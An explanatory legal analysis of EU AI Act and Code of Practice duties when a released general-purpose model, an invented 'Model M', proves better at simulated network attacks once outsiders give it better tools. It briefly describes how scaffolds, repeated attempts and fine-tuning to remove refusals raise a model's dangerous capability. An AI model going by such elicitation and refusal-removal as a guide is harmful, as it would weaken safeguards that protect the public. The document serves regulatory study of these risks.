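# Dangerous capabilities found after release: EU systemic-risk duties and the AI Office's powers

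## Capability findings after release, and why incident reporting misses them

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, governs the sale and use of artificial intelligence in the EU. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most of them apply to AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which companies build such products. The chapter's strictest duties, including reporting serious incidents to the European Commission, apply only to the developers of the few most capable models.

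A serious incident requires harm, but people can learn that a model is dangerous well before it harms anyone. For example, a researcher might give a released model better tools and find that it can do something its developer's tests had suggested it could not. Such a result is a post-release capability finding, which means evidence, found after the model came onto the market, of a dangerous capability that its developer did not know about or did not believe the model had at release. If the incident rule does not cover such a finding, another part of the Act has to, and which part depends on a few defined terms.

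### The Act's terms and dates

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. Large language models are the usual example. A systemic risk is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models on record. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because foreseeable effects count as well as actual ones, a systemic risk can exist before anyone has been harmed.

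Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations) to train it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from March 2025, estimates that a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on criteria that include evaluations of its capabilities, its number of users and its access to tools. An alarming test result could therefore be a reason to designate a model below the threshold, but it would not change the legal class of a model already above it.

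The provider is the company or other body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for payment or free of charge. It need not be European. A model is placed on the market when it is first made available in the EU, so this happens only once, and a capability finding may come months or years later. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. In the Act, every reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission.

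Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 ("the Code"). The Code is voluntary, and providers that sign it are called signatories. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's page about the Code, the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small group of providers whose models carry systemic risk. However, the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act from 27 July 2026, describes codes of practice as having limited legal effect and giving no presumption of conformity.

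Providers of new models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce this only on 2 August 2026. From that date it can request information, obtain access to models or have them recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide on a website that reproduces the Act. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported that penalties also could not be imposed before then. Under Article 111(3), in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply. The amendments of July 2026 postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems (products in sensitive areas such as biometrics), but did not change these dates, the definition of a serious incident or the duties for models with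 systemic risk.

### How a released model turns out more capable

A model's test score also depends on the test set-up, so changing the set-up can change the score substantially even when the model stays the same. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite capabilities that emerge unexpectedly after deployment as one reason why audits before release may not prevent every incident.

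The prompt and the tools are the easiest things to change. A language model on its own only produces text. To make it act, developers wrap it in software, often called a scaffold, that runs its commands, feeds the results back to it and prompts it for the next step. A model breaking into a test network might find a password early on but lose track of it before reaching the machine that needs it. A scaffold that keeps a file of notes would prevent that failure without any change to the model. The European Commission names scaffolding as one way a model below the state of the art may come to pose a systemic risk.

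Small repairs of this kind have large effects on long tasks. If a model must get all *n* steps of a task right, and succeeds at each with independent probability *q*, it completes the task with probability *q^n*. With ten steps, a model that gets each step right 79% of the time finishes about one run in ten. At 95% per step, it finishes about six in ten. In real tasks a model can often recover from a mistake, so the formula is a simplification, but this compounding is why a modest improvement in tools can look like a jump in ability.

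More computing time per answer also helps. The model can reason for longer before it acts, or it can try again. If one attempt in ten succeeds, seven independent attempts give about a 52% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 0.52), and twenty give about 88%. A low success rate in the provider's tests is therefore less reassuring than it looks, at least where failure has little consequence for the attacker. On a real network, failed attempts may alert the defenders.

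Further training changes the model itself, and the provider may do this in an update. If the provider has published the model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training), anyone with enough hardware and skill can also train it to add new skills or remove its refusals. The European Commission acknowledges that safeguards are easier to circumvent or remove once a model is open. It also warns that a company that modifies somebody else's model may become the provider of a new one, and in March 2025 it called the question of when this happens difficult.

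Lastly, the tests may improve. The provider's testers may have used a practice network with a fault that made the last step impossible, or a scoring program that rejected valid solutions. They may also have asked for the wrong thing. When someone later builds a better test, the score rises even though neither the model nor its tools have changed.

Only further training adds capabilities to the model. Better prompts, tools and tests and longer computing time bring out capabilities it already had on the day of release, so the public has had access to them since then, whether or not anyone knew how to use them.

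### Model M

Model M is an invented example of a general-purpose AI model. Its provider used more than 10^25 operations to train it, so the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. Before release, M completed a simulated multi-step attack on a computer network in one of the provider's ten test runs. It has been on the EU market since 1 March. On 10 July, outside researchers using a new tool set show that M completes the simulated attack in 6 out of 10 runs, but nobody has used it in a real attack.

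The provider could not fairly treat this result as noise, even though ten runs are few. Given seven successes in twenty runs overall, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide in the same direction about three times in a hundred, by Fisher's exact test, the standard test for such small samples. The provider could fairly ask for more runs, and it could ask whether a simulated network resembles a defended one.

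The example is undated, but it assumes that the Commission's enforcement powers are in force and that M came to market after August 2025, so the longer period for older models does not apply. It leaves open whether the provider signed the Code, because the route differs for signatories and non-signatories.

### Why M's result is not a serious incident

Under Article 55(1)(c), providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must track and document relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report it "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). For signatories, the Code sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

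Everything then turns on what a serious incident is. Article 3(49) defines it as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

- (a) a person's death, or serious damage to someone's health;
- (b) a disruption in the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- (c) a breach of obligations that EU law imposes in order to protect fundamental rights;
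- (d) serious damage to property or to the environment.

M's result meets none of these. No one has died or fallen ill, the network was a simulation, and nothing of value broke. It is doubtful that there was an incident or malfunction at all, since M carried out a task that the researchers set it in a test environment. If anything failed, it was the provider's estimate of the model in February, and a poor estimate is not a malfunction of the system.

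A lawyer who wanted M's result reported might try two arguments. The first is that the definition includes harm to which an incident leads "indirectly", and that a working attack method will eventually be used to harm someone. But "indirectly" only allows a looser connection between the incident and the harm, and the harm must still occur. Other definitions in the same article do cover harm that has not happened yet. Systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" effects, and a "widespread infringement" (a breach of EU law that affects people in several member states) includes conduct that "is likely to harm" them. Article 3(49) has no such words, and it is hard to believe that the omission was an accident.

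The other argument, based on point (c), also fails. The argument is that the AI Act is itself meant to protect fundamental rights, so M's provider may have infringed an obligation of the right kind if it assessed its model badly. But the infringement has to result from an incident or malfunction of the system, and the supposed breach here would lie in the provider's own conduct before the researchers ran anything. Official guidance does not settle the matter. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents concerns Article 73, the parallel duty for high-risk AI systems, and does not address Article 55(1)(c), as the law firm Freshfields points out.

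Wei and Heim divide an incident into stages. It starts with a hazard, a dangerous condition in the system, which becomes a "situation" once the system is exposed to the outside world. Only after that come events, which are either near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) or events that do harm. M is a hazard that customers have been able to reach since March. The test of 10 July was not even a near miss, because the attack was simulated and could not have harmed anyone.

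Wei and Heim treat the stage at which a report falls due as a choice for whoever designs the system, and the choice in Article 55(1)(c) to wait for a serious incident has some merit. A company generally knows when its product has contributed to a death. It is much harder to judge which of testers' many worrying results deserve a regulator's time, and a duty to report them all might overwhelm the AI Office. But waiting for an incident delays reporting. Suppose that in September a criminal uses M, with the same tools, to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The provider must now report a serious incident. Before that, it could have told the AI Office about the July result, but Article 55(1)(c) did not require it to.

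### The routes that remain

Several other provisions could still apply to M. Article 55(1)(a) and (b) require providers to evaluate the model and to assess and mitigate its systemic risks, even if it has caused no harm and whether or not they signed the Code. A signatory may also have to update its Model Report, the document in which it tells the AI Office why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. Outside testers, such as a government institute, can take their findings to the provider or the AI Office. Under Article 90, the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal warning, known as a qualified alert. The Commission can demand documents and answers from the provider under Article 91, evaluate the model itself under Article 92, and call for measures under Article 93, up to removing the model from the market.

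## The duty in Article 55 itself: a provider that did not sign the Code

On 18 July 2025, Meta announced that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, he objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and set stricter requirements than the Act.

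In September 2026 the Code's official web page, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), still did not list Meta as a signatory. It lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant here. Meta is therefore a good test case for what the Act requires by itself, since the Code's more detailed commitments do not bind it.

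Meta's assistant, Muse, can shop, book travel and send emails for its users, and runs on Meta's Muse Spark model, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners*. On 30 November 2026 the Commission confirmed that Meta had told it of Muse's coming release in the EU, Κωστάκη reported in *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν* (2026) for the Cyprus News Agency. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that builds its own model into its own product and offers that product in the EU also places the model on the market. If Muse Spark is above the threshold of 10^25 training operations, Meta will owe the Article 55 duties for it from the EU launch at the latest.

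### What the article requires and what the recitals add

Under Article 55(1)(a), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider must evaluate its model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm, as an attacker would. Under Article 55(1)(b), the provider must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". This covers risks that may stem from the model's development, placing on the market or use.

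Neither duty depends on harm, so Model M's result of 10 July is relevant to both. M became more dangerous because outsiders gave it better tools, a source of risk that the legislature had in mind. According to the EU AI Act's *Recital 110*, systemic risks can arise at any point in a model's life and depend partly on how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use.

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of a law's preamble. EU courts use them to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain. The wording that most plainly covers a released model is in a recital. According to *Recital 114*, the European Commission's online copy of that paragraph, providers "should continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks". Its examples include post-market monitoring (gathering information on a model's capabilities, use and effects after release) and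 appropriate measures "along the entire model's lifecycle". Article 55(1)(a) and (b) do not contain the words "continuously", "post-market monitoring" or "lifecycle".

The European Commission's *Recital 115* is less helpful, because it states the duty to assess and mitigate without the word "continuously". It mentions the model's lifecycle only in connection with cybersecurity, with the qualification "if appropriate", and reporting to the Commission begins when a model has caused a serious incident.

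### Whether the duty lasts after release

A provider in Meta's position could argue that Article 55(1)(a) and (b) require only one thorough assessment, before release. The word "use" does not obviously refute this. A careful provider considers before release how people will use its model, so "use" may describe what the provider must consider without specifying when. Where the legislature wanted a continuing duty, it wrote one into the article. Providers must "keep up-to-date" their technical documentation under Article 53 and "keep track of" serious incidents under Article 55(1)(c). Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, but only for high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models. On this view, a recital cannot supply what the legislature left out of Article 55, and Recital 114 itself refers to model evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". And since the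 Commission can fine a provider for a breach, the provider should be able to tell from the law what it has to do.

This is a respectable argument, but it does not fit the word "mitigate". Suppose M's provider runs a filter that blocks requests to attack computer networks. The filter reduces the risk in July only if it is still running in July. If the duty ended at release, the provider could switch the filter off on 2 March, the day after M came to market, without breaching Article 55(1)(b). Hardly anyone would accept that result. So the duty to mitigate must last as long as people use the model. The duty to assess can hardly end sooner, because a provider that stops assessing the risk cannot know whether its filter is still good enough.

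The Act's treatment of older models supports the same reading. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. They can no longer assess those models before release, so Article 55(1)(a) and (b) must require them to do work on models already in use. This shows that the duty continues after release, though it does not prove that a provider must repeat an assessment it has already made.

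Updates create another difficulty for the narrow reading. The European Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run, the main round of training on a great deal of data. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same model's life, so an update is not a new placing on the market. If one assessment before release were enough, a provider could assess a weak model, release it, and then train it into a much stronger one without ever assessing the result. The Commission rejects the possible reply that a large enough update makes a new model. That reply would also require a rule for how large is large enough, and the Act contains none for a provider's own updates.

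The Act's purpose gives some further support to the reading that a provider may not ignore what it learns about its model after release. The Act aims to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and the opposite reading would do little for safety, given how often better tools and tests reveal new capabilities. This support is limited because the Act also aims to promote innovation, which a company can cite against almost any burden.

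The better view, then, is that the duty to assess and mitigate risk under Article 55(1)(b) continues after release. The case for a standing duty to repeat model evaluations under Article 55(1)(a) is weaker. Point (a) more naturally means that a provider must use good tools whenever it runs a test, which leaves open how often it must run one. One could still argue that a test from February no longer reflects the state of the art in July, once researchers have built a better tool set. In most cases this will not matter much, because if outsiders produce strong evidence that the old result was too low, the provider can hardly assess the risk properly under point (b) without testing the model again.

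The Commission takes the broad view of both duties. Under its guidelines, a provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks under Article 55(1) continuously, for each model, throughout the model's life. The guidelines use "must" where Recital 114 uses "should". A provider may combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions, and the measures should be "effective, adequate, and proportionate to the systemic risks". The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, and no other body enforces these duties. A provider that preferred the narrow reading would probably have to defend it in court.

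### No deadline and no duty to report a finding

Even on the broad view, Article 55(1)(a) and (b) set no deadline for reassessing a model after new evidence appears. Signatories have deadlines under the Code. For a non-signatory, the word "continuously" rules out waiting for years, but it does not settle whether three weeks or three months is too long. The Commission refers to "regular intervals" without specifying their length.

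The two points also do not require the provider to tell the AI Office what an assessment found. This omission looks deliberate, since the next point, Article 55(1)(c), does require providers to report serious incidents.

The Act's notification rules are much stricter for computing power than for capabilities. Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the 10^25 threshold or it becomes known that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the figure before the large pre-training run starts, so the notice may come before the model is trained. The provider does not have to give comparable notice if a model already on sale turns out to have a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks.

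There is one exception. A provider whose model passes the threshold may try to persuade the European Commission that the model nevertheless lacks high-impact capabilities. If the Commission agrees, the provider no longer owes the Article 55 duties. But the Commission has stated that its decision will require the provider to notify it again if the underlying facts change substantially, or if it becomes known that they were substantially incomplete or wrong. A dangerous capability found after release could well meet that condition. Oddly, a provider exempted from Article 55 would then have a clear duty to report the finding, while a provider still subject to Article 55 would not.

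According to the guidelines, the AI Office "expects proactive reporting" by providers of models with systemic risk, whether they follow a code or comply by other means. It does not specify what they should report or when. A non-signatory that did not report a finding would fall short of this expectation, but its silence alone would not breach any express provision. The Commission would have to show that the silence made the provider's assessment or mitigation inadequate, which is possible but harder to prove than a missed deadline.

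### How far the documentation duty helps

Article 53(1)(a) comes closest to filling the gap. It requires a provider to draw up technical documentation of its model and keep it up to date, including "its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". The duty to update is in the article itself, so it does not depend on a recital. The amendments of July 2026 did not change this wording, according to the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 53*. The Commission says the duty covers the model's entire life.

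If M's provider tests the model again after 10 July, it must therefore record the new results. It is less clear whether the provider must record the outside researchers' result if it has run no new test. "The results of its evaluation" could mean any evaluation of the model, or only the provider's own. The wider meaning seems better, because documentation showing one success in ten would not be up to date in any useful sense if the provider knew of six in ten under better conditions. But a provider could argue for the narrower meaning.

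The duty is weak because the provider keeps the documentation and has to give it to the AI Office only "upon request". National authorities can also obtain it, but they may ask the AI Office to request it for them, according to the European Commission. If nobody asks, a provider can record a worrying result accurately, file it and comply fully with Article 53(1)(a). The AI Office would usually need some other reason to suspect a problem before it asked. Article 53(3) has the same limit, because it obliges providers to cooperate as necessary with the Commission when the Commission uses its powers.

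The record is still useful because it shows what the provider knew. Once the AI Office asks for it, an out-of-date record is also a breach, which the Commission can prove without first establishing how dangerous the model is.

A provider's business customers may learn of a new capability before the regulator does. Article 53(1)(b) also requires the provider to keep up to date the information it gives to companies that build the model into their own products, and this information must give them a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations". According to the European Commission, the provider must make it available without waiting for a request. If such a company believes that the provider has infringed the Act, it may complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2), giving reasons. M's result could reach the AI Office this way, but the route is unreliable because the provider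 could describe the new capability in general terms, and a customer that depends on the model has little reason to complain about its supplier.

### How a non-signatory must show compliance

A provider that refuses to sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55(1) as one that signs, but must show in another way that it meets them. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a European harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply, to the extent that the standard covers the duty. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

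According to the European Commission, the provider must present arguments for why its own methods are adequate, and the Commission then assesses them. Article 55(2) does not set a date for this or require the provider to repeat it when new evidence appears. Meta's notice that Muse is coming to the EU would not by itself satisfy the provision, because announcing a product does not explain how its maker controls the risks.

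The Commission's approach to non-signatories became firmer during 2025. In its March questions and answers, it wrote that their measures "may include reporting to the AI Office". In its July guidelines, it wrote that they "will have to report the measures they have implemented". They should also explain how these measures meet the Act's requirements, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis", which compares their measures with those in the Code. A gap analysis is only an example, but it shows that even companies that rejected the Code will be measured against it. Meta would have to explain what it does instead of following the Code's rules on updating a Model Report, and why that is good enough.

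This duty could lead a provider to disclose a finding indirectly. If M's provider responds to the July result by restricting what the model may do, the restriction is a new measure, and the provider will find it difficult to explain when reporting it without mentioning the result. The AI Office most needs to hear from a provider that does nothing, but that provider has no new measure to report.

The European Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models for evaluation, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. The Office will typically want more detail from them, including about changes made to a model over its life. For signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine. Whether this makes not signing unattractive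 depends on how often the AI Office sends such requests. A company that expects few might reasonably prefer the Article 55 duty, which sets no deadlines, to the Code, which sets many.

Kaplan's complaint that the Code goes further than the Act has some merit here, because the wording of Article 55(1)(a) and (b) sets no fixed period for reporting a new assessment. But a company that objects to legal uncertainty gains little by relying on the Act alone, because it then has to guess what "adequate" means and learns that it guessed wrong only when the Commission disagrees.

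### Open release

Publishing a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama, does not lighten any of these duties if the model has systemic risk. Article 53(2) exempts providers of free and open-source models from the two documentation duties, and Article 54(6) exempts them from appointing a representative in the EU, but neither exemption covers models with systemic risk. Article 55 has no open-source exemption. The provider of an open model with systemic risk therefore has to evaluate it, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents, protect it against cyberattack and document it, like any other provider of a model with systemic risk.

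How much of this the provider can do after release depends on whether the model's weights are public. If M runs only on the provider's own servers, the provider can add a filter on 11 July that applies to every user. If the weights are public, people already hold copies that the provider cannot filter or withdraw. It can still test the model again, reassess the risk, stop offering the download, warn the companies that protect computer networks, and withhold the weights of its next model.

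The legislature acknowledged in Recital 112 that the measures needed to comply with Article 55 may be harder to carry out after an open release, and the European Commission concludes that providers may need to assess and mitigate the risks beforehand. This is better understood as a reason for extra care before release than as support for the narrow reading of Article 55, because a provider that cannot mitigate much later should leave a safety margin for what testers may find after release.

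The provider of an open model also cannot easily pass its duties on to whoever modifies it. As an indicative test, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For M, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Training a model to drop its refusals normally takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who does this to M would not become a provider under this test. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. By implication, it can foresee the effects of at least some smaller ones, and its assessment should take them into account.

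### Model M with a non-signing provider

Suppose M's provider has not signed the Code, M runs only on the provider's servers, and the outside researchers send the provider their result on 10 July. On the better reading of Article 55(1)(b), the provider must now reconsider the risk. It should repeat the test with the new tool set and more than ten runs. It should also find out whether M can attack a defended network and how many people could build or obtain the same tools. In the meantime, it could block the kind of request the researchers used, or allow such requests only from customers whose identity it has checked. It must add its new results to the technical documentation and update the information it gives to customers who build on M. No express provision of the Act requires it to send the AI Office anything, though the AI Office would expect to hear from it.

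A slow provider might start new tests in October, finish them in December and restrict nothing in the meantime. Under Article 55(1)(b), the Commission has to show that this response was inadequate, whereas under a fixed deadline of, say, one month, it would only have to show when the provider learned of the result and when it acted. The provider can contest every step of the Commission's case, and will point to the small sample and the simulated network. The Commission can answer that doubts about a result are a reason to run more tests soon, and that blocking one type of request for a few weeks would have been a minor burden. The Commission has the stronger argument, but M would have been available without new safeguards for about five months before anyone had to justify it.

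To show adequate means of compliance under Article 55(2), the provider will have described how it monitors its models after release, and that description may make the Commission's task easier. If the provider wrote that it reviews outside research every month and repeats its tests within six weeks of a serious finding, the Commission can measure its conduct against those periods. They are not statutory deadlines, but a provider that called its own procedure adequate will struggle to explain why it did not follow it. A well-advised provider may therefore keep the description vague, and the Commission would have to press for dates when it assesses the means of compliance.

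In this version of the example, the researchers know about the result and can publish it or write to the AI Office. If the provider's own staff had built the tool set and seen the six successes, the provider would have the same duties to assess, mitigate and document, but nobody outside the company would know to ask about the result.

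## Updating the Model Report when a released model proves more capable

Now suppose that M's provider did sign the Code. By the time M came to market, the provider had given the AI Office a Model Report arguing that M's systemic risks were acceptable, and had promised to revise the report if that argument stopped holding. The detailed rules are in the safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who led the drafting groups. After a capability finding, the chapter requires more of a signatory than Article 55 does, and in some cases sets a deadline.

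### Light tests and full assessments

Under Measure 1.2, a signatory keeps assessing a model throughout the model's life, mostly through lighter evaluations, which may be automated. It runs these at "trigger points" that it chooses in advance and justifies in its Safety and Security Framework, the document describing how it manages systemic risk across its models. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of further training, wider user access, more computing time per answer or a new tool. The signatory also monitors the model after release, for instance by supporting outside research, and takes serious incidents into account. If the results warrant it, the signatory must broaden or deepen this work, or carry out a full assessment.

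If M's provider had set only one trigger point, for 1 June, and had then rerun its February tests, M would probably have succeeded about once in ten runs again, because neither M nor the tests had changed. With a trigger point tied to the appearance of better tool sets, the provider might have found the problem before outsiders did.

A full assessment has four steps:

1. The signatory identifies the systemic risks that the model poses. Four are always on the list: large-scale cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation.
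2. It analyses each risk. This includes testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again.

The signatory must do this before it places the model on the market and again whenever an update to the Model Report is due. It may reuse earlier work that is still appropriate, so M's provider could keep its study of biological weapons and redo the one on cyberattacks.

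The tests in a full assessment must meet a high standard of elicitation, which means bringing out as much of a model's ability as people are likely to attain. Testers must match the skill of likely attackers and use the kind of tools people will use with the model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this standard with what developers report and records practices such as flexible limits on how much text a model may process in cyber tests. Under the Code, an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods is at least 20 business days. The signatory must normally also bring in independent outside evaluators.

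M's February tests may have fallen short of this standard. If ordinary attackers could have built the July tool set in February, the provider's testers should have used something like it. If the tool set depends on a technique that nobody knew until June, the tests may have been good at the time. The provider needs to repeat them in either case.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Under Commitment 4, the signatory defines tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, for each of the four listed risks and explains how it uses them to decide what is acceptable. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary of the framework it wrote under the Code, has three tiers for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model gives at most material technical help with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model gives small organisations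 a substantial boost, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". A Tier 3 model can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

If M's provider used these tiers, the July result would not clearly move M from Tier 1 to Tier 2. M can automate an attack more often than not, but the simulated network may have been much less well defended than a "reasonably hardened" one. The provider cannot rule out Tier 2 until it tests M against a defended network. OpenAI writes that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. The Code does not state such a rule, but it does require a safety margin.

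The margin must allow for weak tests, for safeguards that fail and for capabilities that improve after the assessment. Part of the margin is for chance, because one success in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45% (95% confidence interval). M's provider should therefore have asked in February whether M would still be acceptable if it succeeded almost half the time. That range covers only chance, so the provider also needed to allow for better tools.

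Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop a model, make it available and use it only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The rule must apply after release too, because the measures it lists include withdrawing and recalling a model, and only a released model can be recalled. The signatory must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. If the first repeat tests on M suggest a bad result, the provider cannot keep M available unchanged while it finishes a long assessment. It has to restrict M, add safeguards or withdraw it, and then assess the risk again.

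### The reasons for release and the conditions that would defeat them

Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report must give a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. From the start, it must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. OpenAI commits in its framework to document both.

How useful this is depends on how precisely the signatory writes. M's provider might have written that M's risk is acceptable because M rarely completes a multi-step attack, and that this would no longer hold if M succeeded in more than half of the runs with any publicly available tool set. If the July tool set is public, the result appears to meet that condition, and the provider could dispute little except the number of runs. But if the provider had instead listed "a significant increase in offensive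 capability", whether the result met the condition would still be entirely open to dispute in July. Providers therefore have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording. The AI Office sees the wording at release, which is the best time to object.

A justification can also rest on safeguards rather than on the model's lack of capability. Suppose the provider had written in February that M is good at attacking networks, but that only customers whose identity it has checked can use M for such work. A rise from one success in ten to six would then weaken the argument much less, because the provider never relied on M being bad at the task. Evidence that unchecked users can also use M for this work would defeat the justification. The same test result can therefore require one provider, but not another, to update its report.

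### The update test

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification for why the model's systemic risks are acceptable "has been materially undermined". Harm is not part of the test, and neither is certainty, since reasonable grounds are enough. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- **A listed condition has come about.** This covers M's result if the provider named a success rate, or the arrival of better tools, under Measure 7.2.
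- **The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, or will.** Propensities are tendencies to behave in certain ways, and affordances include access to tools and computing power. The Code mentions further training, additional tools and more computing time as causes. This example covers most capability findings.
- **The model's use, or its integration into products, has changed materially, or will.** A test result alone does not meet this, but it would if customers began to use M with the new tools.
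- **Serious incidents or near misses have occurred, involving the model or a similar one.** M's result is neither.
- **The earlier assessment looks materially inaccurate.** The cause may be a development that undermines the old tests as a guide to the real world, a material improvement in testing methods, or something else. This is the best fit for M.

M's provider would struggle to argue that M's capabilities have not changed just because its weights are the same as on 1 March. The Code's examples of changes in a model's capabilities or affordances include extra tools and extra computing time, neither of which alters the weights. The argument is stronger when only the test has improved, because M is then no more capable than before. But in that case the earlier assessment was inaccurate, which is a separate ground for updating the Model Report. Together, the examples on changed capabilities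 and inaccurate assessments cover every way a released model can turn out to be more dangerous than its provider thought.

Both examples include the word "materially", however, so they leave open how large a change has to be.

### Deadlines, and a calendar for Model M

The strictest deadline applies when the provider deliberately changes the model. If such a change triggers an update, the signatory must finish the full assessment and the updated report before it offers the changed model on the market. This would apply, for example, if M's provider trained M further and this made M much better at attacks.

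When a discovery triggers the update, the signatory need only complete it "within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for it, and the Code does not specify a number of days.

Separately, a signatory must give the AI Office an updated Model Report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, even if no one has discovered anything new. The signatory need not send the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if it will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk the signatory has identified.

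Once an update is "confirmed", the signatory has five business days to give the AI Office access to it. Samwald and colleagues define a confirmed report as one that has received the approvals the signatory's own procedures require. The five days therefore start when the signatory's managers sign, so a signatory has more time if its managers are slow to sign.

The calendar below shows how a conscientious provider might handle M's result. It ignores public holidays and assumes that 10 July is a Monday and that M is among the provider's most capable models.

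| Date | Step | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | M comes to market, and the AI Office has its Model Report | Measure 7.7 |
| 10 July | The provider learns of the result and temporarily blocks similar requests | The example |
| 21 July | It finishes a larger set of runs with the new tools, which confirm the result | Assumption |
| 24 July to 18 August | It evaluates M fully, with outside evaluators | 20 business days, which the Code calls appropriate for most evaluations |
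| 25 August | It decides whether the risk is acceptable, and its managers approve the updated report | Assumption |
| 1 September | Last day to give the AI Office the update | Five business days after approval, and six months after release |

Only the last date is a firm deadline, and the provider had 53 days to meet it. The Code does not require the provider to tell the AI Office anything about the result during that time. But a signatory that waited until October to start testing, like the slow provider in the earlier example, would miss a deadline that the AI Office could cite. Missing it would not in itself breach the Act, because the Code is voluntary, but the provider would lose its easiest way of showing that it complies with Article 55.

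The firm date also depends on luck. If the researchers had produced their result on 10 September, just after a routine update, the next six-monthly report would not have been due until 1 March. If M were an older model that the provider had since surpassed, no six-monthly date would apply, even though people can misuse an older model just as well. And if the provider planned to release a stronger model on 20 September, it could skip M's report of 1 September. In all these cases, the provider would still have to update the report within a reasonable time, but that deadline is vague.

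A provider could rely on the exception for unchanged models, arguing that it owes no six-monthly report because M has not changed since March. It would then have to explain why additional tools count as a change under the Code's grounds for an update but not under this exception, so a consistent reading favours the AI Office.

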